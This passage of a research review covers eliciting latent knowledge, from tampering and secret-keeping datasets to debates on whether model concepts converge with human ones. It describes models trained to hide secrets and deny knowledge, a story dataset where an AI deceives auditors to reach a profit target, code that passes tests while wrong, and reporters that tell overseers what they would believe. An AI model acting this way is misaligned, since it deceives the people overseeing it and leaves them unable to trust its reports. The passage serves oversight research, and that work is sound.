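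The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements from the code. They had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three measurements indicated that the diamond was present in half of the untrusted examples, but it was actually there in only 40% of them and gone in the other 10%. The task was to tell these two groups apart without labels showing which was which.

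Four techniques did better than simple baselines. The paper's text says that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but its summary of results says that all four did. One of the four trained a probe on the model's activity in examples where the measurements disagreed, on the theory that failed tampering corrupts the readings of some sensors but not others. It then applied the probe to examples where all the measurements agreed.

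The methods did worse on the other three datasets. One contained stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. Looking for signs of tampering worked best on these stories but was far from perfect. Another contained functions that pass all their tests and may still be wrong. For example, a function meant to add two numbers can pass by doubling the first one, if every test adds a number to itself. None of the techniques closed much of the gap between the baselines and a probe trained on the truth, partly because the models were bad at judging these programs in the first place.

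People could have checked most of these answers too. A programmer can run the vault code and look in the list, and the researchers had reference solutions for the functions. For the stories, GPT-4 decided whether the AI would reach its target, so the answer treated as true was a model's judgment, though a person could read the same story. The experiment comes closer to the vault than the quirky models do, because its measurements can mislead an observer who sees nothing else, but the tampering was written in code that people could read.

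### Secrets that models were trained to keep

More recent work tries to recover facts that a model was trained to withhold. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the model's training examples or prompt. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activity with sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows what word a model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer.

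*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended the idea to subtler secrets. Its Taboo models hid words such as "gold", "moon" and "flag", which a person could sometimes guess from the hints. A second kind of model followed an extra instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols, and refused to reveal the instruction. A third answered as if the user were always a man, or always a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. Its answers could look harmless, so a person reading them was less likely to discover the secret.

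Most people can't read the Base64 instruction by eye, but any computer can decode it, so the evidence gap is small. In all three cases the researchers knew the secret in advance and could check what their methods recovered.

*MechELK* (2026) tests a method based on sparse autoencoders on questions with known answers, including 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs and 1,200 factual questions put to quirky models. The first set comes closer to testing for a human simulator, because a reporter that repeated popular misconceptions would get many of the questions wrong. But a well-informed person would get them right, so the set can't show whether a reporter is giving the truth or what an expert would believe.

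*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to reveal knowledge that a model withholds by training a second persona within the model itself, with direct access to the model's internal states. Many earlier methods instead train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activity. Someone would still have to judge whether what the persona revealed was true. If the judges had only the camera footage to go by, the persona could learn to satisfy them by saying what a person would believe from the footage, just as the reporter could.

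A better experiment would use facts that people cannot perceive but can look up. Retinal photographs would be suitable, because doctors can't tell a patient's sex from them without special training but can find it in the patient's record. Researchers could train a reporter using only questions that doctors can answer from the photographs, then ask it about the patient's sex. A reporter that simulated an untrained doctor would do no better than chance, while one that translated the model's knowledge could do much better.

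### Better instruments

The most direct way to close an evidence gap is to make the evidence visible. If the vault's staff had a filter that amplified the playback pattern, they could correct the 50 labels. The direct translator would then match all 10,000 labels, while a reporter that simulated an unaided person would match only 9,950.

However, a reporter that simulated a person *with* the filter would also match every label, and it would miss any later tampering that the filter didn't reveal. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but do not want safety to depend on them. They think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. *some hacky elk ideas* considers withholding some kinds of sensor data from the system altogether. This works best when fooling the withheld sensors takes different work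 from fooling the rest.

An instrument helps an overseer only if people can interpret its output. Friedl and colleagues give a historical example in which a telescope settled a question. Astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet existed, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed Neptune. They also describe a drone that uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. A person who receives the same list of measured points as the drone's AI can still be unable to make out the shapes of the objects.

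Staff could also create the evidence themselves by staging thefts with a recorded feed and labeling them correctly. If they added 100 staged thefts to the original 10,000 clips, the direct translator would match 10,050 of the 10,100 labels and a simulator of an ordinary viewer would match only 10,000, so training would favor the direct translator over the simulator. But a reporter that predicted what the labelers themselves knew would match all 10,100, because it would report the staged thefts but not the 50 real ones, which the staff had mislabeled. The staff would still need to find and correct those 50 labels, and even then the direct translator would only tie with this reporter.

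None of this helps much with a concept gap, because people can use a better camera to see the pattern that a model responds to and still not know what the pattern means.

### Training on easy cases

A developer can also train the reporter only on cases that people are sure about, then test it on harder ones whose answers are known by other means. Restricting the training data this way addresses the evidence gap by keeping out mislabeled clips. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce errors further, such as having another AI point out how a label might be wrong and rechecking the few examples that most affect the reporter's answers. If a reporter needs 10,000 clips, the error rate should be well below 1 in 10,000.

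Clean labels don't break the tie described by the second theorem, so the outcome depends on which reporter the training method tends to produce. The experimental evidence on this conflicts. Mallen and colleagues' probes generalized well from easy questions to hard ones. But when Roger and colleagues trained a probe only on trusted stories, it scored well below 0.5 on the untrusted ones, which means it tended to rate faked successes as more genuine than real ones.

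The method could also work despite an ontology mismatch if the model represents the human concept the same way in easy and hard cases. A translator trained on simple thefts might not recognize sophisticated ones if the model used different categories for them.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

A human simulator judges each clip separately, so its answers may form a pattern that makes no sense across many clips. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which some plans make the vault's computer repeatedly access one part of its memory. People can see this happening but do not realize that it helps corrupt the camera. Given such a plan, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and an independent 1% chance to the system stopping the thief, so the camera will show a diamond about half the time.

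The direct translator reports these probabilities. The human simulator answers as a person would, and a person gives tampering and a successful defense a 1% chance each. Whenever the camera shows a diamond, the human simulator therefore rates the two as equally likely explanations. Over many clips, it reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defense about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the picture, but if the two were independent, it would report both in about 6% of clips. An overseer could notice this discrepancy without knowing what happened in any particular clip.

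A reporter might learn to adjust its answers to pass the check. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they don't know whether it would take less computation than answering honestly. Mallen and colleagues tested a much simpler consistency method, which looks for a direction in the model's activity that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. A person's mistaken beliefs can satisfy this rule as easily as the truth can. In the hardest test, the method recovered 54% of the difference between false and true answers, compared with 75% for the best method trained on labels.

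Consistency checks mainly address the evidence gap, since nobody has to see the hidden signal. They can also expose a bad translation when the model's categories differ from human ones. But people must state every check using their own concepts, so the checks can't test anything that lacks a human name.

### Constraining the reporter and watching for anomalies

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters for complexity or computing time. They hope that looking up information already in the predictor will be easier than simulating a person. If so, the penalty could favor reporters that look up the information, even when people lack the evidence to tell the two kinds apart. But the Game of Life example shows how this can fail when the model's categories are very different from human ones.

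Other researchers proposed identifying a human simulator by how easily it could be adapted to related tasks, such as predicting how uncertain people would be. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a human simulator written in a deliberately obscure form that nobody could adapt to any other task. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating directly, even this obscure simulator could be simpler than a direct translator.

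Developers could also train several reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering, which is what Christiano and colleagues would do in practice. One honest reporter would be enough to flag the tampering, but if all of them were trained on the 50 mislabeled clips, they might all learn to simulate the staff.

Anomaly detection learns what the model's activity looks like in trusted cases and flags activity that looks different, so it does not require a correct answer from any reporter. Mallen and colleagues trained their detectors only on Alice's easy questions, and the best ones distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. This approach could help with either gap because it can flag a change without anyone having to name what changed.

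In the vault, most of its alarms would be false. Suppose its scores for normal clips and hidden thefts follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.95, a threshold that flags 10% of normal clips will catch about 85% of the hidden thefts. Among the 10,000 clips, that is about 43 correct alarms and 995 false ones. The staff could not tell the correct alarms from the false ones by watching the clips again, but they would have to open the vault only about 1,040 times instead of 10,000.

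## Whether model concepts converge on human ones

Direct translators, like the tools for looking inside a model, work best when the model's concepts resemble human ones. Some researchers expect this resemblance to grow as models improve, because every capable system has to deal with the same world. Premise 2 holds that some of what models represent matches no human concept. If these researchers are right, that may rarely matter in practice.

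### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth has developed the most detailed version of this view, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. An abstraction is a short summary of a complicated system that leaves out most of the detail but still supports good predictions. *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a computer chip. One could in principle track every electron, but the voltages at various points predict the chip's behavior almost as well. For most purposes, one can ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a logic circuit. According to the hypothesis, there is a limited set of good summaries like these, and many different minds and machines will come to use them.

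The main reason to expect model concepts to converge on human ones is that most details have no predictable effect at a distance. A mouse running from a cat gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise drowns out their effects before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and to almost anything else that has to deal with the cat. Different systems may still use different summaries. One might track how fast a gear is turning and another how hot it is, but neither will track the motion of one particular atom inside it.

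*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives everyday evidence for convergence. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers also find what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and they can sometimes merge separately trained networks.

The paper's main contribution is a theorem about when one observer's concepts can be translated into another's. A *latent* is a variable that an observer uses to explain observations without observing the variable itself. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas. A latent Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

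- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the parts are independent, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ). Λ accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so the remaining uncertainties H(Λ | *X*₁) and H(Λ | *X*₂) are zero, or close to it.

For example, anyone can estimate the temperature of a gas in a sealed container from a small region of it. Once they know the temperature, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

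Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ and agree on how to divide their observations into these parts. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may be very different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of Alice's.

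The "if" half holds because either part is enough to determine Alice's latent, so the parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. For the "only if" half, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, *X*₁ must then determine it, and the same reasoning applies to *X*₂. The result also holds under small violations of the conditions, with some uncertainty in the translation.

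### Two observers of one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone flips it 1,000 times. Alice sees the first 500 flips and Bob sees the other 500. Neither knows the coin's bias, but each can estimate it with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02.

Alice might count 356 heads and estimate 0.71, while Bob counts 343 and estimates 0.69. Either half of the flips is therefore enough to estimate the bias, which is the redundancy condition. Mediation holds exactly, because someone who already knows the bias is 0.7 learns nothing about Bob's flips from Alice's.

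Bob may not think in terms of probabilities. If he records the odds of heads against tails, he will write roughly 2.3 to 1. Alice can convert this to a probability by dividing 2.3 by 3.3, which gives 0.7. She could still recover the bias from his notes even if they contained a great deal of other information.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case with two batches of 1,000 coin flips. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the summary is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the summary, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen nothing. Nearly all of the 0.058 bits comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the summary.

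### A fact that only one channel carries

Suppose someone put an ultraviolet mark on the coin before Alice's flips and washed it off before Bob's. Alice's camera records ultraviolet, so she sees the mark. The mark doesn't affect how the coin lands, so Bob's 500 flips contain no trace of it. It therefore fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem gives no reason to expect Bob to have a counterpart for it.

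The same thing happens when the two parts are sensors instead of periods of time. If only a near-infrared camera records a peach's bruise, someone who has just the ordinary photograph lacks the evidence to detect it, no matter how good their concepts are or how closely those concepts match the model's.

Redundant information can be invisible to people too. In the chest X-rays that Gichoya and colleagues studied, models could usually predict race from a small part of the image, so information about race nearly meets the redundancy condition, yet radiologists could not see it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both observers make the same predictions about the images.

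A guaranteed translation may also be too complicated to use. "A function of Bob's latent" could be a one-line formula or a program larger than either observer. The theorem would therefore not stop training from favoring the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' Game of Life example. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction fails, a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long to fit inside the AI. Interpretability would then offer at best "some weak correlative heuristics which won't generalize well". He puts the probability of such a failure at about 10 to 20%.

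### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Experiments are needed to show whether networks learn similar concepts, because the theorem shows only when concepts can be translated. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of the world outside. On this view, photographs and captions are two kinds of shadow, and good enough models of either will recover the same world.

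To test this, researchers measure *representational alignment*, the degree to which two systems treat the same inputs as similar or different. This makes it possible to compare networks whose internal numbers have nothing in common. The main experiment with pictures and text works as follows:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record how each represents them.
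3. For each picture, find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. Do the same for its caption with the language model.
4. Count how many of the ten match, divide by ten, and average over all the pictures.

A score of 1 means that the two models agree on every neighbor. Random choices would score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models, and better vision models also showed greater similarity. Longer, more detailed captions raised the similarity scores. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues suggest three possible causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favor simple solutions.

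They also prove that convergence would occur in an idealized world, where each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Some training methods teach a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, such a network learns a list of numbers *f*(*a*) for each observation *a* so that

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / ( P(*a*) P(*b*) ) ] + constant.

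The left side measures similarity. On the right, P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. If snow and sleds appear together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4, plus the constant. Every event has one picture and one description, so these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, and both networks learn the same similarities.

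Real captions omit details. If "a peach" describes both bruised and unbruised fruit, the text doesn't distinguish them, and the proof fails. Huh and colleagues accept that models with fundamentally different information can't converge completely. They suggest that the information shared by the two inputs limits how closely the models can agree.

Their study of color shows that this ceiling can be higher than one might think. In language models trained only on text, the distances between colors closely resemble the distances that people perceive. A model can learn about a sense it lacks from text written by people who have that sense. Birds leave no written record of the nonspectral colors they see, so a language model can learn about their experience of those colors only from biologists' reports.

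The highest score for a vision model and a language model was 0.16, about 16 times what chance would produce but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### What the similarity scores measure

In 2026, several teams examined whether the similarity scores support the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common.

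A network's width and depth can both raise similarity scores by chance. *Width* is how many numbers a network uses to represent each input. Some studies measure alignment with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in another, not only those between nearest neighbors. If both "models" are just lists of independent random numbers, the expected CKA is roughly *d* / (*d* + *n*), where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of inputs. With a width of 1,024 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5. *Depth* matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck.

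Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows how high a score can get by chance. They set a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescaled each real score *s* to

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

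A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. The team concludes that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between those close neighbors or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from the team's university, EPFL, reports that the original researchers responded constructively when the team contacted them before publication.

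However, the ten nearest of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, and they may count as near only because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much larger collections. Its main pair of models scored 0.135 with 1,024 pictures but only 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, a vision model might reasonably match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, and a language model might reasonably match the photograph's caption with one for a different car of the same make.

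Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that scale explains at least part of this drop. Ten neighbors out of 15 million is a far stricter test than ten out of 1,024. When the number of neighbors grows in proportion to the collection, the score stays close to stable. Koepke and colleagues found the same thing. But in their control comparison, two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept their agreement as the collection grew, so a large collection does not destroy agreement by itself. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange things differently within them.

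Shi, Han and colleagues also question the correction for chance. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, correcting the best match over all layers turned an upward trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). They could predict this drop from each model's own features, without comparing the models, which suggests that the correction can erase a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after the correction. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging in their overall arrangement.

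Even a high score would leave much uncertain for concept-level oversight. It would show that two models group inputs in similar ways, but they could be using different evidence to do so. A feature that accounts for a small part of a model's activity would barely change which pictures the model represents as most similar, but it could still have a large effect on the output. The score also compares two models, so it reflects human concepts only indirectly.

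### Convergence among models of matter

Models of chemistry are a useful comparison because much of their data doesn't come from human senses. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in a molecule as a string of characters and others as the positions of its atoms. The representations of these two kinds of model matched more closely than those of the best pairs of vision and language models in earlier work. Materials models that predicted energy more accurately had representations more like those of the best model in the study. A measure of the representations' overall arrangement gave similar results to a nearest-neighbor measure.

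The team then tested the models on structures very different from their training data, such as molecules for the many models trained on inorganic materials. Nearly all the models' representations became similar and contained little information. By some measures, the models agreed more on these structures than on familiar ones, although their predictions were worse. Models can therefore agree because they fail in the same way, and not only because they have discovered the same thing.

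The training data also influenced a model's representations more than its design did. When the team grouped the models by similarity, two versions of the same model, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, ended up far apart.

These results are good evidence that models can converge without photographs or captions to guide them. They are weaker evidence that models converge on *human* concepts, because Edamadaka and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with chemists. Models could converge with one another and still have concepts that people lack. For example, they could all learn the same useful property of molecules, one that chemists have no name for.

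### Overlapping umwelten

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) explains the agreement without assuming there is one best way to represent the world. It applies von Uexküll's term "umwelt" to any system whose data, senses, goals and resources limit what it can pick up. Two systems will have similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap.

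On this account, current models have a lot in common. People took the photographs, chose their subjects and named the categories, and engineers often borrowed their designs from what they knew of the brain. The models and the human brain therefore share a human-centered umwelt, so experiments that compare only such systems can't show what a system with a different umwelt would learn.

The two hypotheses imply different things about the remaining differences. If all good models approach one ideal representation, the differences should be errors that shrink as models improve. Bosch and colleagues instead expect many of them to be systematic and useful. For example, a network trained to distinguish dog breeds learns different features from one trained to find tumors, but neither represents reality less accurately than the other. They also doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would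 represent the world as a person does.

They accept that some representations may be shared very widely. Sight, touch and echolocation, for example, can all reveal that something solid is in the way. But they would explain this by a need many animals share, not by an ideal model of the world.

The account is weak because "constraints" is such a broad term. Once two systems turn out to be alike or different, researchers can nearly always find a shared constraint, or a missing one, to explain the result. The hypothesis has content only if they say beforehand which constraints matter and how much.

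### Agreement that breaks under pressure

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an online essay, draws an analogy from evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but look alike because they all had to swim fast. Their similar shape also depended on having a backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no backbone, look nothing like sharks.

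The essay predicts that concepts will converge in the same way. All thinking uses energy, so any system benefits from compressing what it knows. A full physical description of an apple has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, but for many purposes a few numbers for its position and motion are enough. Almost any system that had to deal with apples would arrive at this shorter description. Other concepts may depend on a particular design, sense or type of training, as the shark's shape depends on a backbone.

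A model's concept can match the human one on every ordinary input and still differ from it on others. The essay's main example is adversarial images, on which classifiers and people disagree although they agree about ordinary photographs. A classifier trained on several resolutions at once is much harder to fool with such images, so whether the two concepts match on them seems to depend partly on the network's design.

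Even rare disagreements between a model's concept and the human one can matter for oversight. Suppose a model's concept of "honest" agrees with the human one in 999 of every 1,000 ordinary plans. A reviewer who checks 100 plans at random has only about a 10% chance of finding any disagreement. Now suppose a system generates 10,000 plans and carries out the one that the model rates most honest. The two concepts will disagree on about ten of the 10,000. If the model overrates some of those ten, the system may well choose one of them, even though such plans are rare.

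The essay raises this concern about Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that some people believe has a sound general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, it might survive when a more powerful system relies on it. If it is only convergent, it could work well for years and then fail when a lot depends on it. The essay doesn't say which it is. A commenter who defends natural abstractions guesses that "good", as people understand it, is not one of them.

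The same commenter questions how different the two hypotheses are. Natural abstraction relies on pressures to predict well and to save time and memory, which apply to nearly every learner. The real dispute is over how many concepts these two pressures can determine by themselves.

### The argument from physics and instruments

A more philosophical objection is that agreement among current models, however broad, cannot show that they have converged on reality itself, because all their data has passed through instruments people designed and choices people made. Satellites photograph the regions their operators care about, at a resolution the operators selected, and medical scans reflect the categories doctors use for diagnosis. Adding more kinds of data only widens this record of the world as people measure it. Agreement among models trained on the record could therefore reflect the structure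 of the world or only the way people measured it.

Physics gives some reason to doubt that there is a single description for every model to converge on. Temperature is the standard example of a natural abstraction, but to derive the laws of heat from the motion of particles, physicists have to decide which microscopic states to count as the same and make an assumption about the early universe. The theories that work at different scales also do not always blend smoothly into one another, and each has its own basic objects.

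Defenders can answer the point about temperature. In Wentworth and Lorell's gas example, chaotic motion wipes out nearly all the information in one region about a distant one, except for quantities such as temperature. This is true regardless of who observes the gas. An observer can group the states differently, but that grouping will be worse for predicting distant parts of the gas.

The point about instruments is harder to answer. It seems right as a warning about metaphysics, but it is weaker as an argument about oversight. An overseer needs the model to share human concepts, and it matters little whether it shares them because both have found the true structure of the world or because people supplied the data. Training on human data should make shared concepts more likely for the things people write about and photograph. Problems would arise with data that people collect but do not describe.

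The data people collect can also contain information they don't know about. Photographs of the retina, for example, contained information about the patient's sex that no doctor had noticed. A model can therefore learn things people don't yet understand, even though it is limited to what human instruments record.

### Whether different senses prevent shared concepts

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post critical of Wentworth's hypothesis, uses the example of two systems that see the same scene, one through a color camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first will develop a concept of "blue". If defenders of the hypothesis then require the systems to have similar cameras, environments, constraints and goals, the hypothesis comes closer to the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical concepts.

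In a comment on the post, a defender of the hypothesis fully accepts only one of these conditions, that the systems must deal with mostly the same environment. Their senses can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the systems must be before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts once people could detect them. The commenter does not require the systems to share goals, and accepts that the hypothesis is false if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals and constraints do not converge.

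The post illustrates how goals shape concepts with two programs that play on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white border around a black center. Each program needs to save memory, so the first will probably develop concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "center". Another commenter replies that if both programs play on one board, each has to predict the other's moves and so needs the other's concepts. That holds if the programs are capable enough and have a reason to predict each other. Learning another's concepts can still be slow, as it took scientists years to work out what a honeybee's dance means.

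The infrared example supports the defenders on premise 2 more than on premise 1. It shows that people can acquire concepts for things they cannot sense, given instruments and time, but people lacked these concepts until they had the instruments. An overseer who has to approve a model this month can't wait for new concepts to be developed in this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic than Wentworth, expects convergence to depend on the type of concept. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he writes that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts to do with action, and least on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, what people find "easy to understand" depends on the human brain, and an AI might instead group problems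 by which of its own methods work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values and *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, to be heavily reflective.

If he is right, success with concepts such as "Texas" or "dog" is weak evidence about the concepts that safety depends on. Another commenter offers a partial answer, arguing that representing what people value is efficient for an AI that has to predict them, since people act on their values and talk about them constantly. Researchers might then be able to find human values in the model as facts about people, though the model's own goals could still be entirely different.

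### Whether more capable models are more human-like

The evidence is mixed, partly because "human-like" can refer to a model's categories, its resemblance to the brain, or how easily people understand its parts.

Some measures of similarity between models and humans rise with capability. As language models get larger, the distances between colors in them become more like human ones. Huh and colleagues also cite work that found substantial similarities between networks and the brain. But Bosch and colleagues cite later work in which networks that performed better did not necessarily match the brain more closely. Networks also rarely reach the *noise ceiling*, the best score possible given how much the brain measurements vary, so they miss something that people's brains share.

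Other measures level off or fall. When Koepke and colleagues added recent language models to the original test, agreement with vision models levelled off. Colin and colleagues found that units in the general-purpose image models they tested were harder for people to understand.

Even networks with the same design don't always learn the same things. *Natural Abstractions* describes a study in which networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations in different orders. It also describes work that found that image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify pictures in a similar order.

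The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested a curve relating a model's capability to how easy it is to understand, which could account for some of this. On his curve, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they can't fully represent the concepts they need. Models near human ability become clearer again as they acquire familiar concepts, and models well beyond it may become obscure as they find better ones. AlphaZero fits the last part of the curve fairly well. Researchers have found standard human chess concepts in it, as well as unfamiliar ones that they taught to grandmasters, so the program's superior ability did not put it permanently beyond human understanding. But AlphaZero is only one case, and chess is a narrow domain with exact rules.

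The curve also predicts that the trend will depend on the subject matter. A model can be near human ability at recognizing furniture and far beyond it at predicting how proteins fold, and an average over all its tasks would hide this difference.

### What would separate the positions

Most of the existing evidence fits all of these hypotheses, because they all predict agreement among systems trained on human data. They differ on less familiar cases:

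| Observation | Natural abstraction or Platonic | Umwelt | Convergent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models learn from smell or echolocation, with goals unlike human ones | They still share many concepts with today's models | They form separate clusters and share concepts only where constraints overlap | They share basic concepts, such as solid objects, but not those tied to one sense |
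| Researchers compare many capable models with different designs | Differences shrink as the models improve | Differences persist, and follow from data, goals and design | Some differences persist, especially under new designs |
| Researchers search hard for the input that best fits a model's concept | People still recognize the result, if the concept is natural | No definite prediction | People often fail to recognize it |

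For image classifiers, adversarial pictures and model metamers already provide some evidence on the last row, and this evidence favors convergent abstraction. Defenders of natural abstractions can object that their hypothesis is about general-purpose systems, not classifiers with one narrow task. The test would be more convincing with a capable general model and concepts such as "honest" or "harmful", for which people could judge the results of the search.

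The first row needs models that hardly anyone has built. Bosch and colleagues recommend exploring smell and echolocation for this reason. The models would have to be good at a wide range of tasks, or defenders could fairly blame any difference on a lack of ability.

For the second row, researchers should fix the method of comparison before they see the results. That means choosing the layers in advance, correcting for chance, and testing both coarse and fine distinctions. The disputes of 2026 arose largely because different choices on these points gave different answers.

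The argument from physics and instruments yields no prediction that would fit in the table. Any new data would also come from instruments, so no result of this kind could refute the argument.

An experiment aimed directly at oversight would test whether people can learn the concepts that models share. Researchers could find units that many separately trained models have in common but that nobody can label, coach people on examples, and test whether they can predict how the units respond to new inputs. If people learn most of them, the vocabulary they share with models can grow to cover what models find. If people fail even with good instruments and long practice, the models will have converged with one another but not with people.

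## Ways to narrow the gap

Developers can narrow the gap by training a model to treat pictures more as people do, or by using instruments and teaching to help people detect more of what the model detects. Changing the model may discard real and useful signals. Extending human perception keeps those signals, but it takes a lot of expert time, and people may still not understand what an instrument shows them.

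### Teaching a model what people find similar

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test from cognitive science in which a person or a model picks the odd one out of three pictures. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most image models pick the cat because they rely more on background color and texture. As in the tests of texture and shape, people and models give different weights to features that both can detect.

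Google DeepMind's AligNet, published in *Nature* in November 2025, uses such judgments to change how a model arranges pictures. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, followed these steps:

1. They started with an existing collection of human odd-one-out judgments. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same work, it holds 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, about pictures of 1,854 objects.
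2. They froze a large image model and trained a small adapter on top of it, so that pictures people consider similar would get similar representations. This was the teacher. The adapter raised its agreement with people from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and the practical maximum is about 67%, because people often disagree with one another.
3. They used the teacher to sort about 1.3 million other photographs into clusters. They then drew 10 million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how similar the teacher found each pair.
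4. They tuned other image models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

The teacher is needed because the original collection has so few pictures. Lampinen and Greff report that powerful models trained directly on them overfit immediately and forget many of their earlier skills.

The students learn probabilities, not just choices. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the representations of pictures *i* and *j*, the probability that *k* is the odd one out is

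exp(*S*ᵢⱼ/τ) / [ exp(*S*ᵢⱼ/τ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ/τ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ/τ) ],

where τ controls how strongly the most similar pair dominates. Suppose τ is 1, the fox and the cat have a similarity of 3, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 1. The starfish is then the odd one out with a probability of 79%. Training moves the student's three probabilities toward the teacher's. A penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values, so that it retains most of what it already knew.

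To test the students, the team collected new judgments from 473 people on three kinds of comparison:

| Kind of comparison | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two pictures of one category and one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

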